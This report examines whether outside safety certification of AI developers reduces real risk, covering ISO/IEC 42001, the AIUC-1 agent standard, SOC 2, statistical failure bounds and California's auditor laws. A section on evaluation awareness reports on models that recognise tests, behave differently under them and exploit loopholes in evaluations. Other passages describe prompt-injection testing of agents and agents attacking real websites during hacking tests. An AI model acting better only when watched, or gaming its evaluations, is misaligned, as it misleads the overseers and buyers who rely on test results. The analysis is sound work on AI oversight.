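# Safety certification for AI developers and whether it reduces real risk

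## What a safety certificate is and what it claims

A safety certificate is a written statement by an outside body that a firm, or one of its procedures or products, meets a stated standard. Food producers, manufacturers and software companies have held similar certificates for decades, and customers, insurers and governments use them when deciding whom to deal with. AI developers can now get them too. Laws and proposals would make these certificates much more important, because a developer might need one to get computing power, sell to a government, buy insurance or gain some protection from lawsuits.

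Safety certification became a pressing issue in 2026. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked real business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' hacking skills, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Three US states have laid the groundwork for outside audits of the most capable models, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under a voluntary accord with the White House.

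A buyer, insurer or regulator who sees a developer's safety certificate can conclude that, on a certain date, an outside body had seen enough evidence to state that a named part of the firm met a named standard. The certificate does not by itself establish that the developer's systems are unlikely to hurt anyone. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on what the standard covers, which part of the firm the certifier examined, and what kind of evidence it saw.

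### The chain behind a certificate

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes many of the standards that certificates refer to, and it defines the vocabulary of certification with its sister body, the IEC. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines certification as a third party's statement that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. A third party is independent of the firm and has no interest as a user in the thing it checks. An outside consultant who acts for the firm and under its control counts as part of the firm. The requirements may be detailed or quite general, and the statement is not by itself a legal guarantee.

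A dairy that wants to show supermarkets that it handles food hazards well can seek certification to ISO 22000. This is a management-system standard, which covers how a firm organises, documents and reviews its work. It sets no limit on the bacteria in a pot of yoghurt. ISO wrote the standard but does not certify anyone against it. Independent and largely private certification bodies issue the certificates under their own names and are responsible for them, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. The dairy chooses one of these bodies, signs a contract and pays the fees.

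A careful company, such as a dairy, chooses an accredited certifier, which is one that a higher authority, usually a national accreditation body, has approved as competent and impartial. Accreditation is the certification trade's answer to the question in the title of Desai's (2026) opinion piece on the White House accord, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai is the CEO of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

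NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the international rules for what happens next. An audit is a check of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a report. The auditors first read the dairy's documents (stage 1) and then check whether staff follow them (stage 2). They interview people, watch the work and look through records, on dates agreed with the dairy in advance. They see only a sample, and they must tell the client that this introduces "an element of uncertainty". People at the certifier who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. If the auditors found a major fault, the certifier must verify the fix before granting it. For a minor fault, an acceptable plan to fix it is enough, so a newly certified firm may still have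 known faults.

The certificate lists the firm and its sites, the edition of the standard, the dates and the scope, which is the products, sites, model versions and risks that the certificate covers. The dairy's certificate might cover yoghurt from one plant but not ice cream from another, and an AI developer's might cover a product for business customers but not the unreleased models that its researchers are testing. Anyone can normally ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is. But the certifier needs the client's written consent to show the audit report to others, unless the law requires otherwise, so a buyer who sees the certificate will often not have seen the evidence.

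The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, in each of the first two years, and reviews the whole system in the third before renewing the certificate. Between visits, the firm must report any change that could affect whether its system still meets the standard. The certifier suspends the certificate if the system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or if the firm will not allow the follow-up audits. *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, from the international certifier DNV, gives as examples a client that does not respond adequately to the faults auditors found and a system that no longer matches the organisation after an acquisition. Most suspensions last no more than six months. If the firm does not resolve the problem in the time allowed, the certifier withdraws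 the certificate or narrows its scope. The international rules do not include accidents among their examples of grounds for suspension, but an accident matters to the certifier if it exposes a failing in the system.

*Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), until 2026 the world association of accreditation bodies, lists some things the supermarket can't conclude from the dairy's certificate. The dairy may still have to recall products, nobody has certified the yoghurt itself, and the certifier has not verified that the dairy complies fully with food law. Verifying that remains the authorities' job.

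Much of the outside checking that AI developers accepted in 2026 does not go through this chain. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break out of an isolated test computer. The result can serve as evidence in an audit, but somebody still has to set the passing score. In November OpenAI announced that staff of four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety work, and told reporters that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) found the same gap for audits of the most powerful models in general. Without a written standard, there is nothing to certify against. The assessors may well look harder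 at a model than a certifier would, but they produce a report, which a buyer or insurer cannot treat as a pass.

### Procedures, products and outcomes

Certificates also differ in what they are about. The dairy's is a procedure certificate: it covers how the firm works. The best-known certificates, to ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment, are of this kind, and the bodies behind them have been frank about the limits. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* describes the standard as setting requirements for a firm's quality management system and none for its products. On the environmental standard they went further. It defines no specific level of environmental performance, they wrote in IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001*, and a certificate does not necessarily indicate that the firm will be able to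 prevent environmental accidents. (A single general text took the place of both documents in 2019.)

A product certificate covers a single product or a design that the maker copies many times. For example, a laboratory strikes sample helmets under set conditions, and the certifier states that this model of helmet meets the limits in the standard. That is closer to what most buyers want to know. The claim depends on the tested sample being the same as the product in use, which is a fair assumption for helmets from one production line but a weaker one for AI, because developers update their models often. Krywko also reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that models adapted their behaviour to the person they seemed to be dealing with. The effects were small on average, but they make it harder to infer ordinary behaviour from behaviour under test. A product certificate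 for an AI model would apply to one version under the test conditions, and any wider claim would need further justification.

An outcome certificate covers measured results, such as injuries per million hours worked or tonnes of a pollutant released last year. ISO/IEC call confirming that a claim about past events or results is true "verification". Of the three things a certificate can cover, results are the closest to harm itself, but they describe only the past, and the events must be frequent enough to count.

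People can easily mistake a procedure certificate for a product certificate, and the rules for certifiers are meant to prevent this. A firm with a certified management system may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. For AI, the certifier must also state on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, a requirement NABCB includes in its checklist.

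### Hazard, risk and a ladder of evidence

*Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who write standards, defines a hazard as a possible source of harm, and risk as a combination of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The likelihood depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. For example, bacteria in raw milk are a hazard, and the risk depends on how much of the milk people drink and how it is treated beforehand.

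The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk society accepts in a given context. It advises standard writers to avoid the word "safe" where it adds no information, because the public tends to understand it as "protected from all hazards". By that advice, the phrase "safety certificate" is doubtful.

The committee that writes a standard can decide how much risk is tolerable for hazards it already knows, or it can leave that assessment to the firms that use the standard. Management-system standards generally leave it to the firms. An auditor of an AI developer's management system must check that the firm has used its own risk assessment to identify the controls it needs, and that the assessment adequately reflects the firm's activities. The second check gives the auditor some room to object. But the auditor has no external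 risk limit to hold the firm to, so the paperwork can still be in order when the firm has judged a large risk acceptable.

It helps to sort evidence about safety into four steps, each harder to establish than the one before.

| Step | In a dairy | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written | A rule that all milk must reach a set temperature | A rule that agents under test must run on isolated computers |
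| Controls operating | Records and observation show that staff heat every batch | Logs and inspections show that the isolation is in place on every test machine |
| Hazards removed | Milk leaving the plant carries no dangerous bacteria | Agents under test have no route to outside systems |
| Harm reduced | Fewer customers fall ill than otherwise would | Fewer outsiders suffer break-ins than otherwise would |

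A written rule shows what managers want, but staff may skip it on a busy night, so a certification audit has a second stage that checks whether they follow it. Even a control that works as written can leave the hazard in place. For example, milk can reach the required temperature and then pick up bacteria from a dirty filling machine that no rule mentions. ISO/IEC rank design changes that remove or reduce a hazard first, guards second and instructions to users last, because even well-designed guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions.

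Removing a hazard does not necessarily reduce harm, because the fix may introduce a new hazard or exposure may grow. For example, if a developer halves its system's chance of harm per use and use then triples, expected harm rises by half.

Inferring good controls from a good safety record is also unreliable. A firm without accidents may have good controls or may just have been lucky, and where disasters are rare, it takes a long time to tell which. A firm with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one.

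A management-system audit mostly provides evidence for the first two steps. Product tests can provide evidence for the third, but only for the hazards they cover. Establishing the fourth requires comparing the harm that certified firms do with the harm they would have done without certification.

### Finding safer firms or making firms safer

Nobody can observe that last quantity directly, so researchers usually compare certified firms with uncertified ones. If the certified firms do less harm, the reason may be a selection effect, meaning that firms that were already safer were more likely to seek certificates. Certification may also have made the firms safer, because preparing for the audit turned up faults or because managers feared losing the certificate. The change in harm that certification itself causes is called the treatment effect. Selection can also work in the opposite direction.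 If firms with bad records seek certificates to win back customers, certified firms may look worse than others even where certification made them safer.

A certificate can be useful to an insurer even if it only identifies developers that were already safer, because developers that have fewer accidents, for whatever reason, cost less to insure. A buyer choosing between two developers can use it in much the same way. But as a certificate becomes more valuable, more firms will seek it for the reward, and the earlier difference between holders and non-holders may fade. This selection effect is much less useful to a regulator who wants to make certificates compulsory. Once every developer in the market has one, certification no longer distinguishes them, and any gain has to come from excluding firms that fail and from changes in those that pass.

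People who work on AI assessment disagree about where such changes would come from. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. In the same report, Bogen's colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy warned that an organisation assessed only because the law demands it will tend to do the minimum. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's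 *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

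## How AI certificates are produced and what they test

An audit's effect depends partly on what the auditors examine. AI firms can already get a certificate for how they manage their AI work, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and one for a particular AI agent, under the private standard AIUC-1. Researchers have also proposed a statistical certificate that would give an upper bound on how often a system fails.

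### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that develop, sell or use AI systems. In the United States, the accreditation body ANAB first approved a certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received the same approval the following May.

The auditors start with the documents that the standard requires the firm to write. Clause 4 requires the firm to set the scope of its management system, and clause 5 requires top managers to adopt an AI policy. Clause 6, which matters most for safety, requires the firm to assess the risks from its AI systems, decide what to do about each, and assess how the systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The firm must then compare its controls with the 38 listed in an annex and explain why it adopts or leaves out each one. The remaining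 clauses cover staff competence, carrying out the plans, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and correcting faults.

Suppose a firm sells an AI telephone agent that answers questions about flats to rent. In the document review, the auditors might find that the firm lists "agent reveals another customer's details" as a risk and a pre-release test as the control. At the firm's offices, they would then ask the engineer in charge how the test works, pick a sample of past releases, and check each one for test results and the approver's signature.

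Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. One missing signature among twenty releases would probably count as minor, but a firm that had never assessed the impact of any of its products would probably have a major one. At later surveillance audits, auditors would sample newer releases in the same way.

Several of the annex's controls concern the AI system's behaviour. The firm must define how it verifies and validates the system and what criteria it uses. It must also monitor the system in operation, keep logs, and have a plan for telling users about incidents. But the firm chooses the criteria, and no clause sets a maximum error rate, names a test that a model must pass, or forbids a particular output.

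Because firms set their own limits, a firm with a less safe product can get a better audit result. One firm might allow its telephone agent to leak personal data in 1 of 100 test calls, meet that target and pass. A stricter competitor might set the limit at 1 in 100,000, miss it, release the agent anyway and receive a nonconformity, even though its agent leaks data far less often. A good auditor could question the first firm's lax limit but, as with other management-system standards, would have no external limit to enforce.

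There are good reasons for this design, though the certificate is weak evidence about the model and somewhat better evidence about the people around it. One list of tests could hardly suit hospitals, banks and AI laboratories alike, and it would soon be out of date. Auditors of a management system can also find problems that no test of a model would reveal, such as an alarm that nobody reads or a safety manager who has no power to stop a release.

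### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, launched AIUC-1, a standard covering six domains. It has 51 requirements and 130 more detailed controls, half of them mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. Voice agents, for instance, are tested for voice-specific risks, while agents that write code face other tests.

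| Domain | Problems it addresses | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal data or trade secrets | Limit the data that the agent can reach |
| Security | Attacks on the agent, actions nobody authorised | Have a third party attack the agent |
| Safety | Harmful or off-topic answers | Send high-risk answers to a person for review |
| Reliability | Invented facts, faulty actions in connected systems | Have a third party test for invented answers |
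| Accountability | Failures for which nobody answers | Write failure plans and log the agent's activity |
| Society | Use of the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm | Install guardrails against such use |

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. It begins with a gap assessment, in which the firm chooses which agent to certify and learns where its safeguards fall short. After the firm fixes those gaps, AIUC attacks the live system with thousands of simulated situations modelled on real AI incidents. Many of the attacks are prompt injections, in which someone hides new instructions for the agent in a message or document. Others try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools, the other programs it can operate, such as a booking system. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba (2026), which audits against AIUC-1 as well as ISO/IEC 42001, describes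 this as a review of production code, configuration and logs, which examines the product much more directly than a review of policies does.

Published accounts differ on who decides whether to issue an AIUC-1 certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does. According to Schellman (2026), the first firm to audit against AIUC-1, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence, writes the report and gives guidance. If Schellman's account is right, AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and grants the certificate. AIUC also approves the auditors. Sensiba, for instance, had to audit Cresta, a customer-service AI company, while AIUC watched. For ISO/IEC 42001, a national accreditation body that has no role in writing the standard can approve certifiers.

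A firm that passes gets a full report, a certificate and a badge for its marketing material. The certificate lasts 12 months, and testing continues throughout. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's summary of the requirements, lists third-party tests at least every three months for problems including high-risk advice, offensive content, bias, deception and answers outside the agent's remit. AIUC may revise the standard each quarter as new kinds of attack appear.

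For ElevenLabs' certificate, the company's agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if AIUC spread them evenly. ElevenLabs says the tests confirm that its agents are robust for business use, but its announcement gives neither the number of failed tests nor the passing mark. Limebear writes that the certification process produces pass and fail rates for each category, so a buyer should ask to see them.

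A company that builds an agent on ElevenLabs' platform gets its own certificate, and starts with up to 75 percent of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. This reuse makes sense where the same safeguard protects every agent on the platform, but each customer also adds its own instructions, data and tools, which can cause many failures.

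In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to submit. He adds that in the Safety and Society domains, documentation alone can satisfy requirements that call for judgement. The Society domain includes catastrophic misuse, so the evidence may be weakest for the most harmful risks. Zeltser still regards the report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to look for ISO/IEC 42001 as well, because it covers the management around the agent rather than the agent itself.

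### The pairing with SOC 2

Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report. According to a comment submitted to CPPA, California's privacy agency, an accountant examines a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The accountant gives an opinion in a report, so SOC 2 is strictly an audit, not a certification, though vendors often advertise it as one. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report, which ElevenLabs has, also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often several months or a year.

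A SOC 2 examination of the rental-flat agent might show that only authorised staff can open call recordings and that someone approves each software change. The accountant conducting it wouldn't phone the agent and try to trick it into reading out a caller's address.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai describes it as combining a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting. Her firm, Schellman, sells both kinds of work. She calls the offering a promising step but warns that better methods alone cannot guarantee credible results.

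The two halves fit together because AIUC's tests provide evidence of the agent's behaviour at certain moments, and the accountant's examination of change controls can help a buyer find out whether the agent is still the one AIUC tested. Neither half measures harm to people outside the business relationship, and "business risk" is a narrower idea than safety. The accounting half may change soon, because the AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

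### What thousands of clean tests can establish

Simple arithmetic suggests that 5,835 tests may not be enough to settle the matter, even on generous assumptions.

If an agent has the same unknown probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent and a fair sample of real use, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When an agent has passed every trial, statisticians commonly rule out values of p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest remaining value is the 95 percent upper bound on p. For large n, this bound is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

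With 5,835 trials, the bound is 3/5,835, or about 0.05 percent. That rate is low for many purposes, but over 3 million conversations it would still allow about 1,500 failures. The 3 million figure is only illustrative. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than 3 million voice agents, which presumably hold far more conversations than that. The bound also assumes that none of the trials failed, and it rises quickly if some did.

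| Failures assumed in 5,835 trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 3 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | about 1,500 |
| 1 | 0.08% | about 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.29% | about 8,700 |

These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. An agent with a clean record may have a true failure rate far below 0.05 percent, but 5,835 trials are too few to show it. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure. The same limit applies to each risk category. For example, with 417 clean trials for data leaks, the bound for leaks would be about 0.7 percent.

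The assumption of independence is doubtful for tests like these. If a tester makes 5,835 prompts by rewording 500 basic situations, and the agent responds the same way to every version of a situation, the effective sample size is closer to 500 and the bound rises to 0.6 percent.

The assumption of a fair sample is worse, because AIUC's testers choose situations where they expect trouble, and very few people who call a property agency are trying to hijack its phone agent. The calculation may still understate the risk, since an agent that survives thousands of attacks can fail on ordinary calls in ways that no attacker would bother with, such as misunderstanding a regional accent or quoting last month's rent.

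Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 3 million conversations is an attack and all 5,835 trials were attacks. The 0.05 percent bound then applies to 3,000 conversations, where it allows one or two failures. The tests provide no bound for the other 2,997,000 conversations.

The figure is unreliable even for attacks. A real attacker who finds a trick that works will reuse it and tell others, so failures don't occur at a fixed rate like defects on a production line. The calculation also counts a rude answer and a stolen password as one failure each. Adversarial tests are worth running because they are very good at finding specific weaknesses that a developer can fix, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an agent will fail in use.

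### Fixing an acceptable failure rate first

A statistical certificate would reverse the usual order by starting with an acceptable failure rate. A tester would then collect enough evidence to show whether the system meets it. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage procedure of this kind in *Bounding the Black Box*. They argue that the major AI laws and frameworks require risk to be acceptable but never give a number for it.

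In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions under which that limit applies. Levy and Perl insist that choosing the limit is a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, and that engineers or developers should not make it alone. In the second stage, a tester estimates the system's failure rate and calculates an upper bound on it. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the limit. The tester needs access to the system's outputs, including its confidence scores, but not its internal workings, so an outside body could test a commercial product.

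One proposal uses the example of a camera system that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian. It takes its failure limit from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. It divides this allowance among several hazards, including glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in an ageing sensor, and weights each hazard by how often cars encounter it. If glare were present in 1 percent of driving hours and the authority gave it half the total allowance, the system could fail at most once in 20 million hours of glare.

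The tester then takes images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many copies of each, slightly altered with glare or noise. For every copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard mathematical adjustment, the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. Finally, the tester averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

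Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept. They report no measured failure rate for any real braking system, which they say a full validation would require. The limit of one failure in a billion hours would also be very hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, verifying it would take 3 billion hours of driving without a failure, or more than eight years for a million cars each driven an hour a day.

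The proposed method avoids that wait but needs a very large sample. It calculates the sampling margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for almost any data and therefore gives a wide margin. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the figure. With their confidence level of 99 percent and scores that can range from 0 to 1, the standard formula requires at least 2.3 billion billion images to reduce the margin to one in a billion. A computer that checked one image every nanosecond would need about 73 years.

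The bell curve is also a problem. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand images contains almost nothing that far out, so the tester cannot check whether the curve still holds there. Levy and Perl cite an earlier comparison on small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, in which the method's estimates came within 1 percent of the exact answer. That is impressive for everyday failure rates, but if the 1 percent means percentage points, that margin is ten million times larger than the limit in the braking example.

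The calculation also leaves out pedestrians whom the system misses in perfectly clear conditions, because the tester starts from images that the system already gets right. And the method gives a probability per altered image, while the limit is per hour. To convert between them, someone has to work out how many images the camera takes in an hour and how many consecutive errors would stop the car from braking.

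Language models are even harder to certify. When researchers tested them with random typing errors, the scores often failed to follow a bell curve, which the formal guarantee requires. The estimates were still accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points in a case the researchers could check by brute force. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the certified conditions until the scores fit the curve, for example by swapping words for others of similar meaning. That may restore the guarantee, but the certificate would then not cover the typing errors that real users make. The method also excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range.

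The first stage may prove more useful than the second for now. A public limit would let anyone see what was certified and repeat the test to challenge it, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor a bare count of tests allows. For a narrow product and a modest limit, such as one failure in 10,000 scanned invoices, ordinary random sampling could already verify the limit with about 30,000 trials without a failure. This method doesn't yet work for a general-purpose model, because nobody has a list of the situations it will meet from which to draw a fair sample, or an agreed definition of failure in each.

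### When the system changes after the test

Testers examine an agent with a particular model, instructions, tools and safeguards, any of which may change the following week. The property agency might connect its telephone agent to a calendar so that it can book viewings, which gives an attacker something new to tamper with. The company that supplies the underlying model might replace it with a newer version, or an engineer might loosen a filter because it kept cutting off genuine callers. The earlier tests could not have caught a fault introduced by such a change.

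Even with quarterly retesting, an agent can change between tests. A firm that updates its agent every week releases about 13 versions a quarter, and the testers may see only one. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. ElevenLabs' announcement of its certificate does not mention a model version.

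Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update and whenever the system is deployed in new conditions. The tester would draw a new sample and compare it with the same limit, and much of this could be automated. But someone must decide which updates are material. A developer in a hurry has an incentive to call an update minor, and even a small change to an agent's instructions can matter. In tests that Levy and Perl cite, leading language models switched between refusing and carrying out harmful requests in 5 to 20 percent of cases after trivial changes to the wording. A safer rule would treat any change to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards as material unless the developer can show that it isn't.

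An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays valid through most product updates because it covers the firm's procedure for making them. This is convenient for a firm that updates its products constantly, but it only works because the certificate provides little assurance about any one version. A certificate that provides strong assurance about behaviour has to expire much sooner.

### When the model recognises the test

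Tests may also mislead even when nothing has changed since the test. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test, much as a driver slows down near a speed camera. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The model may simply have learned in training to be more cautious with certain kinds of prompt, without any plan to deceive.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The report warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

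In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets that included both. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human comparison group. Both models and people found it easier to spot tests of agents than tests in ordinary chat, which is a problem for certificates that depend on testing agents. The models date from 2025, so these results may well understate what current ones can do.

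Needham and colleagues asked the models to look for tests, but a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not behave differently when it does. Transluce found small effects on average when models adapted to the person they seemed to be dealing with. A small average can still include a few large changes, and a certifier looking for rare and serious failures needs to know about those.

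If an agent recognised 80 percent of its 5,835 trials as tests and always behaved perfectly in those, only the other 1,167 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. If it passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.26 percent instead of 0.05 percent, which would allow up to about 7,700 failures in 3 million conversations. The tester wouldn't know which trials to discard, so running more of the same tests would not solve the problem.

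Evaluation awareness can hide only behaviour that the model is able to hold back, such as helping with a cyberattack or taking an action that its instructions forbid. A telephone agent that quotes the wrong rent because its data are out of date will make the same mistake whether or not it recognises a test. Logs from real use would help to reveal behaviour withheld during testing, if auditors look at enough of them and the behaviour leaves a trace.

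## Laws and proposals for licensed verifiers and mandatory audits

ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and SOC 2 are voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can skip them. In 2026 several American legislatures considered who should check AI developers, and Illinois became the first state to require the largest ones to hire an outside auditor. Most of these laws and bills leave the checking to private firms.

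### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for this division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on their 2019 paper. They argue that governments are too slow and know too little about AI to write detailed technical rules, and that companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the market must hire one of these regulators but can choose which.

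For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum number of serious accidents per million kilometres. One private regulator might rely on simulated journeys and a rival on data from the cars' own sensors, and car makers would pick whichever suited them. If cars under one regulator crashed too often, the government could withdraw that regulator's licence, and the regulator would lose all its clients. That threat has to outweigh the temptation to be lenient with the companies that pay the fees. Credit-rating agencies have faced the same temptation.

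The threat only works if the government can tell that a regulator is failing. It can count car crashes, but AI catastrophes would be too rare to reveal a lax regulator in time. For the most severe risks, the government would have to judge each regulator's methods instead, which requires much of the technical knowledge the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. A supporter could reply that a small expert office can monitor five regulators more easily than it can write rules for every AI system.

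### How California's SB 813 lost its safe harbour

In 2025, California legislators debated a bill with a similar structure, SB 813 by state senator Jerry McNerney. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April. Each body would have submitted its own plan for checking that developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury and damage. The Attorney General could have rejected a plan but not changed it.

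The bill also offered a safe harbour, meaning legal protection from some liability, to developers whose systems were certified. If a certified system injured someone or damaged their property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The person harmed could have proved that the developer was careless and still lost, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

A reasonable argument for such a bargain is that developers who have no duty to get certified need some reward for doing so, and in return the bill asked for more than ordinary care. But in its analysis, the committee objected that liability compensates people who are hurt and gives companies a reason to be careful, and that immunity takes away both. It also pointed out that the bill set no threshold for a certifier's independence from the AI industry and left each certifier to audit its own independence.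 Fathom, which sponsored the bill, expected only a handful of bodies to qualify, including itself. The bill's opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who often sue businesses.

Legislators first weakened the protection and then dropped it, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the verifiers | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
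|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| Later amendment | Attorney General | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, unless the injured person proves otherwise |
| July 2026, with committee amendments | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |
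| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |

The July 2026 version would also have had the commission write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and another for systems that go well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards before passing the bill.

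Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has found to have expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. It may charge developers it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to report its findings on any developer.

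No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary, and the law states that nobody needs an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. If a system causes harm and someone sues, an auditor's check against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the injured person's lawyer can still argue that the developer was careless.

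California will therefore, in effect, accredit assessors without certifying any AI system. It has adopted the licences of a regulatory market without the required outcomes. It has also dropped the provision that most directly tied a verifier's licence to actual harm. Under the 2025 version, the Attorney General could have revoked a certifier's designation because a system it had certified caused significant harm. Under the enacted law, the agency must consider factors such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Harm from an assessed system is not listed, though the agency could perhaps treat a bad enough case as evidence of incompetence.

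### Registering the auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Tests that a company buys only to reassure its customers, such as those for AIUC-1, would probably fall outside that definition.

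Registration requires no examination. The auditor submits its business details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules after giving it a chance to correct the violation.

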